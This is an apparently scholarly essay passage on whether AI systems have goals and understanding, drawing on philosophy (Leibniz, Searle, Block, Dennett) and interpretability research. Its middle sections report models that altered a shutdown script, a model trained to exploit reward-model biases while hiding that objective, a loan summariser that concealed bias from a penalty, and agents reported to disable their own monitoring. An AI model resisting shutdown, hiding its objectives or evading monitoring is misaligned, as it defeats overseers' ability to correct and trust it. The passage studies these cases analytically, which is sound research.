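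Gemini was trying to deceive the President if it believed it was talking to him, and trying to write a good scene if it believed someone had asked for one. An observer who wrongly assumes that Gemini took the President to be real will also conclude that it wanted to deceive him, and each new line of the scene will seem to confirm both mistakes. Alice's call in the poker example was ambiguous in the same way.

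A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to make the model drop the claim. Asking Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. In the MASK scenarios, telling Gemini it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. Smith and colleagues think the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie. An investigator who establishes in one conversation that Gemini knows its own name therefore can't assume that it will know it in the next.

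Training can also produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Smith and colleagues cite a model that learned to summarise loan applications while another program penalised any mention of nationality. The training data favoured applicants from certain countries, and the model learned to describe the others more critically, which conveyed information about nationality without triggering the penalty. The model might have planned this to conceal its bias, or it might equally have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly without recognising that this concealed anything, much as Dennett's chess program brought its queen out early. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but say that deciding would take further investigation.

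They add that a chatbot only talks. We often catch a human liar by comparing words with deeds, but two contradictory statements from a chatbot don't show which one it believes. They suggest that agents might be better subjects, because an agent can act against what it says.

### Was it trying to stay switched on?

In a well-known 2025 test, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models altered the shutdown script, which let them carry on. This looks like self-preservation, and many people took it that way.

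Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish the problems, which it took to be its main job. When the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When the researchers asked Gemini to shut down after finishing the task, it always did.

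That last result works like Ward and colleagues' test for intention, with the finished task as the guaranteed outcome. Gemini no longer resisted shutdown, so it had probably been resisting in order to finish the task. The retest relied on prompts and the model's own written reasoning, and did not require inspecting its weights.

It is less certain how far the result extends. Palisade had also tried firmer wording, including an instruction that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. A later study of thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that resistance varied widely between models and changed with the instruction's wording and its place in the prompt.

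A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* also objected to blaming ambiguous instructions. The commenter suggested that the model may realise that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals, but not consider this enough reason to override an explicit order. A clear order would then suppress the motive without showing that it was absent. The reply distinguished between resisting shutdown to finish a particular task and a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The results are what one would expect from the narrow reason alone, but they don't rule out the general tendency. A member of Palisade's team has since agreed that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, so the two sides disagree less than the original headlines suggested.

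### An audit with a known answer

Nobody could check the verdict on Gemini against an independent record of its goal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a case where such a check was possible. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases and trained it not to reveal that it was doing so.

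The finished model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited biases that it had only read about, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. This is evidence that the model had learned more than a few dozen separate habits, because the description "it does whatever it thinks reward models like" predicted the new behavior and a list of habits would not have.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The successful teams searched the training documents, tried to trick the model into revealing its objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features. Some features that were active during the model's odd behaviour also responded to text about the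 biases of reward models.

This is the best evidence so far that inspection can recover a language model's goal, though the conditions were favourable. The objective had a short description, and the training data contained documents that practically spelled it out. Four teams are also too few to show how much each kind of access helped. Smith and colleagues warn that one can't assume a model believes whatever its trainers tried to insert, which is why the unrewarded biases are important evidence here. In ordinary incidents, investigators have no known answer to check against. In October 2026, for example, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for recent cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

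### Looking for beliefs and desires

Most methods for interpreting neural networks find concepts, such as a chess square or a type of bias. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we also need to know which propositions a system represents and what attitude it takes toward them. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. A system that represents the proposition that an earthquake has happened may believe it, suppose it for the sake of argument, or want it to be true.

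Philosophers call states like believing, supposing and wanting *propositional attitudes*. Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build "thought logging" systems that would record an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. For the maze, a log might read "judges that G is two squares up; wants to reach G; intends to move up". Arghal and colleagues present their probes as part of this programme. The probes provide rough versions of the judgement about where G is and of the planned move, but none provides the entry "wants to reach G".

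Chalmers expects a network's standing attitudes to be in its weights and its active ones in its activations. He doesn't insist that AI systems have minds, and he allows for looser "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

He compares the project with a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing else about him in particular, and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson's earlier version allowed only facts about Karl's behaviour, so Davidson's interpreter knows only Karl's policy, while Lewis's also knows the mechanism. Both interpreters need a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, to infer Karl's desires.

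*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes one way to supply that assumption. The investigator picks out an internal state and checks whether it does what beliefs, desires or intentions typically do. If the state matches exactly one of the three, the investigator gives it that name. But desires typically make a system act, so this check requires watching what the system does as well as reading its activations.

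Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist view in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald also discuss the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which are real, not just "as if" plates, because the best theory of geology includes them. Likewise, if the best theory of ChatGPT's behaviour includes desires, then ChatGPT really has desires, whether or not any separate part of the network stores them.

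If this view is right, failing to locate a goal inside GPT-OSS-20B is not evidence that it lacks one. The view is close to Dennett's and shares the problem of choosing between explanations that fit the behavior equally well. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder sees no way for an interpreter to avoid relying on some standard of how a rational agent would behave.

Such a standard lets us test for beliefs in simple cases. Suppose a model has to bet on a hidden coin toss, and we have a measure of the probability it assigns to heads. If that number really is the model's belief, it should summarise all the information about the coin that the model uses to bet. Learning the actual result should then not help us predict the bet. If it does help, the model used information that the number left out. Wilder reports that language models, especially strong ones, come close to meeting conditions of this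 kind in simple tasks.

It is disputed whether language models are generally consistent enough to have goals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find fairly good evidence that language models have internal representations, but inconclusive evidence about whether they have stable dispositions to act.

### The network or the character?

All this assumes that we know what is supposed to have the goal, which Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) makes less obvious. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, so it must produce the words of many characters. Further training makes the Assistant its usual character. According to this account, the network simulates the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what users see. When an agent says that it wants to finish a task, the want might belong to the network, to the character, or to neither.

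*Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views of how a network relates to its character. Realists say the network takes on the character's mental states, simulationists say it simulates the character, and fictionalists, whose view the paper defends, say it produces a fictional character, as a novelist does. Dung and Thormann (2026) complain that researchers who explain deception as "roleplay" use the word in different and possibly contradictory ways, so two people who both say Gemini was only playing a part may mean different things.

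Goldstein and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly holds that we talk to a "quasi-agent", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, that is tied to the thread of a conversation and not to the model or the hardware. On either view, it is a mistake to look for one set of desires that fits everything a network produces, because two conversations with Gemini involve separate agents or quasi-agents, which can disagree without either being inconsistent.

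Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for evidence inside the networks. They asked the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used its choices to give each task a score. A probe could then predict the scores of new tasks from the model's activations, with a correlation of 0.87. The probe's multipliers define a direction in the activations. The researchers could move the chance of Gemma choosing a given task from about 1 per cent to about 99 by pushing the activations for one task along that direction and those for the other task the opposite way.

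They then gave Gemma a prompt that made it play an evil character. The probe's scores were 4.52 points higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones when Gemma played the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher for harmful tasks when it played the evil character. The scores from a comparison probe, which used a separate network's encoding of the same conversations, did not reverse. So the probe seems to track what the current character favours, not just whether a task is harmful.

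The evil character's preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15), so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences would have done worse than guessing. The actual probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's preferences, which is weak but suggests that the two characters partly share a way of representing preferences. Pushing along the same direction also controlled the choices of every other character the team tried.

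Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a set of preferences shared by the probes from all the characters. Some people suspect that such a set exists because one underlying agent, with preferences of its own, plays every character. The study's evidence is limited because most of the characters came from short prompts. On a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, pushing along the direction did not have the same effect on the model's choices, and a probe for the ordinary Assistant gave almost no information about a version that the researchers had retrained to be a sadist. Characters may be more separate in larger networks.

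The hidden-objective audit shows that a language model's characters can share knowledge, at least. The model had learned not to disclose its objective when it wrote as the Assistant, but it disclosed the objective when researchers had it write the user's half of the conversation. The information was therefore in the network, and concealing it was part of how the model played the Assistant. It is harder to say whether the objective itself belonged to the network or to the Assistant, because training had changed the network's weights to produce an objective about how the Assistant answers people.

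The same question arises in a simpler form with the model in the maze. If the instructions had told GPT-OSS-20B to keep away from G, the same weights would presumably have produced an agent that kept away. Someone who had every weight but not the prompt could not tell which agent was running. A goal that the network has in both cases, such as continuing the text in a fitting way, would not help anyone predict whether the agent will go to G or fetch the key first, because that goal fits every character the network could produce.

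## Does explaining the mechanism leave room for goals and understanding?

Nobody can yet explain, step by step, why the language model in the maze moved towards G. If someone could, the explanation would consist entirely of arithmetic, and many people would take it as proof that the model never tried to reach G or understood the maze. Fortnow's remark that a computer only follows its instructions suggests the same idea. On this view both readers of *Sunfish* are wrong, because its code explains every move without our having to assume that the program wants to win or to get high scores.

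### The mill and the magic

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave a famous early version of this argument in 1714. He imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as if it were a windmill (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*). The visitor would find only "parts pushing one another" and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that one must look for perception in something simple, not in a machine.

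Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, notes that it isn't clear how Leibniz's mill argument works. The argument is weak if it rests only on what a visitor to the mill fails to find. No single gear in a real windmill grinds flour, but a visitor can work out from the gears and stones together that the mill does. Similarly, no single line of *Sunfish* wins a game, but a programmer who sees how the search uses the scoring tables can work out that the program will usually steer towards checkmate. Leibniz could answer that nobody can work out from a machine's parts that it has experiences, and many philosophers who reject the rest of his system agree. The mill is therefore a better argument about consciousness than about goals, at least if having a goal means steering towards an outcome.

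The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reading of Leibniz's mill argument based on unity. For Leibniz, a perception brings many things together in a single perceiver. He held that matter is always divisible into further parts, so nothing made of matter is truly one thing or can perceive. This version applies to brains as much as to mills, which Leibniz accepted because he thought minds were simple substances without parts. But anyone who believes that brains think can't use it against machines alone.

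Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in *ELIZA* (1966) that once someone explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum wanted readers to do this with his own program, ELIZA, which held typed conversations in the style of a psychotherapist.

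ELIZA looks for a keyword in what the user types and applies an associated template. One template matches any sentence in which "you" comes before "me". If a user types "It seems that you hate me", the program puts the word between "you" and "me" into a stock phrase and replies, "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat "refrigerate" the same way. Users themselves supplied a purpose behind such replies. Weizenbaum points out that if a patient mentions a boat ride and a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking.

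In this case the explanation does destroy the reason for thinking that the program understood anything, because it shows that the meaning of "hate" made no difference to the reply. An explanation of another program might show that a word's meaning did affect the reply. Weizenbaum's remark describes a habit of observers, and he gave no argument that the habit is always justified. A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he argued that absolute understanding is impossible for people as well as machines, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation.

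### Would explaining a brain have the same effect?

If a complete mechanical explanation leaves no room for goals, the same should be true of people, because brains are mechanisms too. Malcolm (1968) accepted this in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, arguing that if earlier states of the nervous system explained every human movement, nobody's intentions would ever cause anything they did.

In Malcolm's example, a boy drops a ball and runs after it, and anyone watching would say he is running because he wants the ball. Malcolm then imagines a technician who could predict every movement of the boy's limbs from his nervous system alone, without considering where the ball was, or could even control his limbs. Malcolm thought that if people saw enough demonstrations like this, they would stop regarding each other's behaviour as purposeful.

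Malcolm did not conclude that people have no purposes. Asserting something is an intentional act, so if mechanism rules out intentions, anyone who asserts that mechanism is true of everyone provides a counterexample. He thought mechanism could have been true of a world, but nobody could consistently say it was true of ours. In a postscript he admitted he had not proved the crucial step, that a movement can't have both a complete physical explanation and a complete purposive one. He hoped his paper would provoke a convincing defence of the view that it can.

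In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Dennett argues that a mechanical explanation of behaviour need not rule out a purposive one. He begins with cases in which the mechanical explanation does replace the purposive one. If a man's leg kicks someone and a doctor shows that an epileptic discharge caused it, people stop asking for the man's reasons. Dennett thinks such cases are misleading because the mechanical explanation is very short. If a physiologist needed twenty volumes of fine print to explain a man's ordinary behaviour, people would be much less tempted to infer that he had no reasons for it. People also tend to give physical explanations when something has broken down, so they come to associate these explanations with a lack of reasons.

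He also imagines someone asking whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the answer to 18 × 6. You can do the multiplication on paper and say yes, assuming the calculator works properly. If the questioner says that an amateur designed it, you have to check the blueprints, and if they say they have just dropped it, you have to check the parts. You then leave open whether the machine will calculate correctly. If its wiring forces it to answer 108, the answer is still correct. Likewise, if *Sunfish*'s code forces it to play a certain move, that doesn't make the move any worse as a way of winning.

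Dennett argues that a mechanism can be sensitive to arguments, because presenting one is a physical event that sets off sound waves, moves eardrums and changes the listener's brain. He is replying to the objection that a person with reasons must be open to argument, while nobody can argue with a chain of causes.

A similar point weakens Malcolm's example. If the boy is chasing the ball, light from it reaches his eyes and affects his nervous system, so a technician who tracks his nervous system is indirectly tracking the ball. If the ball bounced left, his brain would change and he would turn left. He might run straight on if he were under remote control. A full account of the mechanism would therefore help distinguish a boy who wants the ball from one who is only being moved.

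Dennett concedes that any finite mechanism, including a person, has some rigidity that an experimenter could expose. A designer could keep adding routines to the digger wasp that repeatedly inspects her burrow, so that she coped with each new trick, but there would always be another trick that defeated her. Dennett infers only that people are imperfectly rational, which was already widely known.

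This supports the view that the two kinds of explanation are compatible, but it doesn't show that any particular machine has goals. Someone who thinks real goals require more than successful prediction can accept that a machine can be predicted in both ways and still deny that it has goals. Others, including Williamson (1988) in *Mechanism and Rationality*, later defended the stronger view that the explanations conflict.

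### Mindless parts

The philosopher Christian List defends a more realist version of Dennett's position. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) considers the objection that AI systems are really just mechanistic devices, though it may be useful to talk as if they were agents. He replies that one system can have several correct descriptions. A neuroscientist describes a person as cells and electrical signals, while a political scientist describes the same person as choosing between parties, and neither description makes the other false. Computers, too, can be described in terms of electric currents or software, and engineers could not do without the software description.

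List quotes Dennett's observation that each of a person's cells is "a mindless mechanism", and that people are made of nothing else. If mindless parts ruled out agency in computers, they would also rule it out in people. List treats the success of an intentional explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

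List also gives a test for whether a description picks out what made the difference to an action. When he raises his arm to vote yes, his intention passes the test, because he would not have raised his arm without that intention and would still have raised it in similar circumstances if he had the intention. The exact state of all his neurons fails, because his arm would still have gone up if one neuron had been slightly different. The exact voltages in a laptop running *Sunfish* fail for the same reason, since the program would play the same move on another laptop. But "this move had the highest score" passes at least as well as "the program wanted to win". The test therefore favours descriptions of the software over descriptions of the voltages, but it does not settle which of the two readers is right.

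After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, many people insisted that it was not intelligent because it only searched "blindly" through positions. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, calls this a fallacy. He argues that if anyone ever explains intelligence, the explanation will consist of smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, as the firing of a single neuron presumably is not. A grandmaster's skill, for example, might come mostly from comparing the current position with 10,000 positions he has studied. He is unaware of the comparisons, so the right position seems to just occur to him, and we call this insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, we would call it blind because we could watch it check all 10,000 positions.

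McDermott has a different reason for denying that Deep Blue is intelligent. He thinks it is so narrow that it can't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it has just won. Reading the program would support this objection, since it contains nothing about subjects other than chess. But the objection has much less force against a language model that can discuss a game as well as play one. By the end of the essay, McDermott is willing to call even Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent.

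Van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, rejects both objections. He argues that with about 35 possible moves in a typical position, no machine could play well by searching mindlessly, so Deep Blue needed rules of thumb, based on human knowledge of chess, to decide what to ignore. He accepts that Deep Blue's narrowness shows it has no common sense, but says common sense is only one kind of intelligence. He and McDermott disagree about how broad an ability has to be to count as intelligence, and nothing in the program would settle that.

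### The man with the rulebook

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a closed room with a rulebook in English. People pass him slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He looks up the characters by shape in the rulebook to find which ones to write down and pass back. The rules are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, yet the man doesn't understand a word. He does everything a computer running the same program would do, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

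Searle later applied the argument to chess. A man who has never heard of the game receives symbols that, unknown to him, describe positions on a chessboard. He looks up which symbols to pass back, and he wins. Searle thinks that the man understands nothing about chess, and that no computer understands chess merely because it runs a chess program.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a laptop. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, including the rulebook and the man's notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Supporters of the reply can say that the memorised rules produce a second mind, whose knowledge the man can't use when someone speaks to him in English.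 Searle found this absurd, but the thought experiment doesn't rule it out, because it shows only that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese.

For Searle, reading the rulebook could not show that the room understands, because any program handles symbols only by their shape. On the systems reply, the rulebook's contents matter a great deal. It might contain templates like ELIZA's, which rearrange words regardless of their meaning, or rules for recording the people and events in a story and using that record to answer questions.

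Searle originally targeted programs that answered questions about stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The question is whether he ate it. If the rulebook produced the answer "no" by using stored information about why people refuse to pay, a supporter of the systems reply would count this as some evidence of understanding. Searle would say that the man in the room had only manipulated more symbols.

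Searle thought that a mechanism can be explained and still have a mind. In his view, brains are machines that understand because of their particular biological powers. He argued that a program simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker would lack these powers, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Critics reply that a simulated calculation, unlike a simulated storm, really is a calculation, and ask why understanding should be more like the storm. Searle never specified the powers in enough detail for anyone to check whether a given machine has them.

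The argument is also less convincing about goals than about understanding. The man in the chess room may not want to win, but the symbols he passes out still steer the game towards checkmate. If "goal" means reliable steering towards an outcome, then the room has one. Searle would call this an "as-if" goal, which leaves open the dispute about whether real goals require anything more.

### A machine that fails when someone reads its program

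In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that we would learn more about by reading its program than by talking to it. Its programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and continues in the same way.

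Block's machine would give answers as sensible as the ones its programmers wrote. But Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. Someone could not discover this just by talking to the machine, but could see from reading the program that it only matched text against a list.

Nobody could build Block's lookup machine. If the user had just 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, its list would need 10⁶⁰ conversations, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block thought this didn't matter, because an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute the claim he was attacking, that intelligence consists in being able to behave sensibly. His opponents can accept this and still argue that any machine that fits inside a building and talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something cleverer than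 looking up answers. In practice, then, its conversation is good evidence of intelligence.

Block and Searle both describe a device that talks well and understands nothing, but only in Block's example does the code count as evidence. Block's machine is unintelligent because of the particular program it runs, so a machine that held the same conversation using a different program might be intelligent. The imaginary book that lists the moves of *Sunfish* is a chess version of Block's machine. Anyone who opened it would find that it never compares future positions, even if its moves suggest that it does.

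To fill in the book, however, someone would have to run *Sunfish* on every position. The comparisons would still have happened, but earlier and in another machine. This matters only if a device's past can affect what it is doing now.

### Identical programs with different pasts

According to the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, explaining a mechanism can leave room for goals and understanding. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because animals have hearts today as a result of what pumping did for their ancestors. Millikan argued that beliefs and desires similarly get their content from the past effects that caused states like them to be kept and copied. Dretske put more weight on learning. In one of his examples, a bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids butterflies that look like it. A state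 in the bird's brain now makes it turn away, and it has this effect because it indicates that kind of butterfly.

Dretske contrasted such cases with a thermostat, in which a metal strip controls the heater because an engineer saw that the strip indicates temperature and wired it accordingly. The strip has a function only because of the engineer's purposes. On this view, a program that learns is a better candidate for having its own goals than one that a person wrote, even though the program that learns is usually harder to read.

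Millikan accepted that, on her theory, if molecules came together by pure chance to form an exact double of you, the double would behave as you do but have no beliefs or intentions, because none of its parts would have a history that gave them functions. By the same reasoning, if a person wrote one copy of *Sunfish* to play chess and chance produced an identical copy, only the first copy's scoring tables would have a function.

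These theories also bear on the evidence from Ethereal, whose author tested numbers and kept those that helped the program win games. On a history-based theory, this testing gives the numbers the function of helping to win, which supports the first reader in a way that the code can't. Checking this would require the test records as well as the program. History could also supply the standard that Kripke found missing in a machine that fell from the sky, since a part malfunctions when it fails to do what it was selected or built to do.

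*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that trained networks have the right kind of history. Training keeps the internal states that lead to better predictions, so it can give those states functions, and a state with a function can be wrong.

The history may still fit several goals. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points partly downwards, so bacteria that follow their magnets swim down, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to them. If moved to the southern hemisphere, the same bacteria swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. Their magnets are working perfectly if their function is to indicate north, but failing if it is to indicate where oxygen is scarce. The agent that ran past the coin poses the same problem,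 because a complete record of its training would not show whether it had been selected for reaching coins or for running to the right.

Many philosophers also find it incredible that your double would have no thoughts. The theories make no difference to prediction either, since identical copies of a program play the same moves. They matter more for judging whether a move was a mistake.

### Explanations that strengthen the case

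Beckmann and Queloz argue that some discoveries about the inside of a neural network strengthen the case that it understands something. If they are right, explaining how a system works does not always explain away its understanding. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They oppose the sceptical view that a language model is close to Block's machine because it relies on superficial statistics about which words follow which.

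One piece of evidence about concepts is a pattern of activity that researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern appeared when the model was given text mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or a picture of it. Only that bridge produced the strongest activity. When the researchers raised the activity to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it generated a reply identifying itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

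Research on Othello-GPT examined how a network represents facts that change. This small network was trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which a single move can change the colour of many discs. It never saw a board or the rules. Researchers left every game with a particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games, out of its training. The network still produced legal moves in those games, which it could not have done by memorising games. Non-linear probes could read the board from its activations with few errors. Simpler, linear probes failed when trained to classify discs as "black" or "white", but were almost perfect when trained to classify them as "mine" or "yours". When the researchers changed the network's record of a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

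The strongest example is a network that learned to add numbers on a circle of 113, where 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full circle. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of them right. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how. The network turns each number into an angle, so that 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn, and combines two angles with formulas from trigonometry:

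cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Turning by 55 steps and then by 71 leads to the same point on the circle as turning by 13. The network scores each possible answer based on the cosine of its distance from that point. The right answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to distinguish them reliably. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds. On one that turned 20 times as fast, 14 would score only 0.44. The network then adds the scores from all the circles, and 13 clearly has the highest total.

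Beckmann and Queloz call this "principled understanding", because one procedure has replaced thousands of separate facts. But the Python expression `(a + b) % 113` also covers every case with one procedure, and hardly anyone would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its procedure, whereas a programmer wrote the Python. That would make understanding depend partly on the network's history, so a network with the same weights typed in by hand would lack it. They could instead accept that the Python expression has a very thin kind of understanding, though Searle would deny that either the expression or the network has any.

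The evidence doesn't support a general verdict on language models. Beckmann and Queloz stress that one network can use a sophisticated mechanism for some tasks and crude shortcuts for others. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by then. So an investigator who finds understanding in some of a model's behavior can't assume it in the rest.

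### What observers think after looking inside

Weizenbaum's remark is also a prediction about people, and a few experiments bear on it. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) used a small robot on tracks that searched a pen for people. Its program consisted of six "drives" in order of priority, such as avoiding obstacles and protecting its motors. Half the participants saw only the robot. The others also saw a live display that lit up each drive as it took control. There were two experiments, one using a video with 45 people and one in a science centre with 55 adults.

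| | Video, robot only | Video, with display | In person, robot only | In person, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanations (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display clearly helped people understand the robot, although some still had strange ideas about it. One participant with a technical education thought it might be about to throw something into a bucket. Wortham and colleagues had expected people who understood the robot better to be less inclined to describe it as having a mind. Instead, more of those who watched the video with the display said it was thinking. The researchers suggest that people may have been surprised by how many steps it takes to get around a room.

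This is weak evidence against Weizenbaum. The difference in the video experiment was only just statistically significant (p = 0.050), the difference in person was not significant, and ratings of intelligence hardly changed in either experiment. The display also left out most of the mechanism and gave the drives English names, such as "Detect Human" and "Sleep", the kind of label McDermott warned about in 1976. People who saw "Detect Human" light up may have been responding to the words. An experiment with a drive called G0034 would help separate the effect of the label from the effect of seeing how the robot works. In a follow-up study, *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its decisions aloud, which improved people's understanding about as much as the display had.

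Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review research on the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than its mechanism justifies. They suggest that people may respond to a fluent chatbot as if it had a human mind even when they know it is a computer program. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that the newer systems may simply produce a stronger version of the same illusion. How long the impression lasts doesn't show which view is right, because a better imitation and a real mind would both make it last longer.
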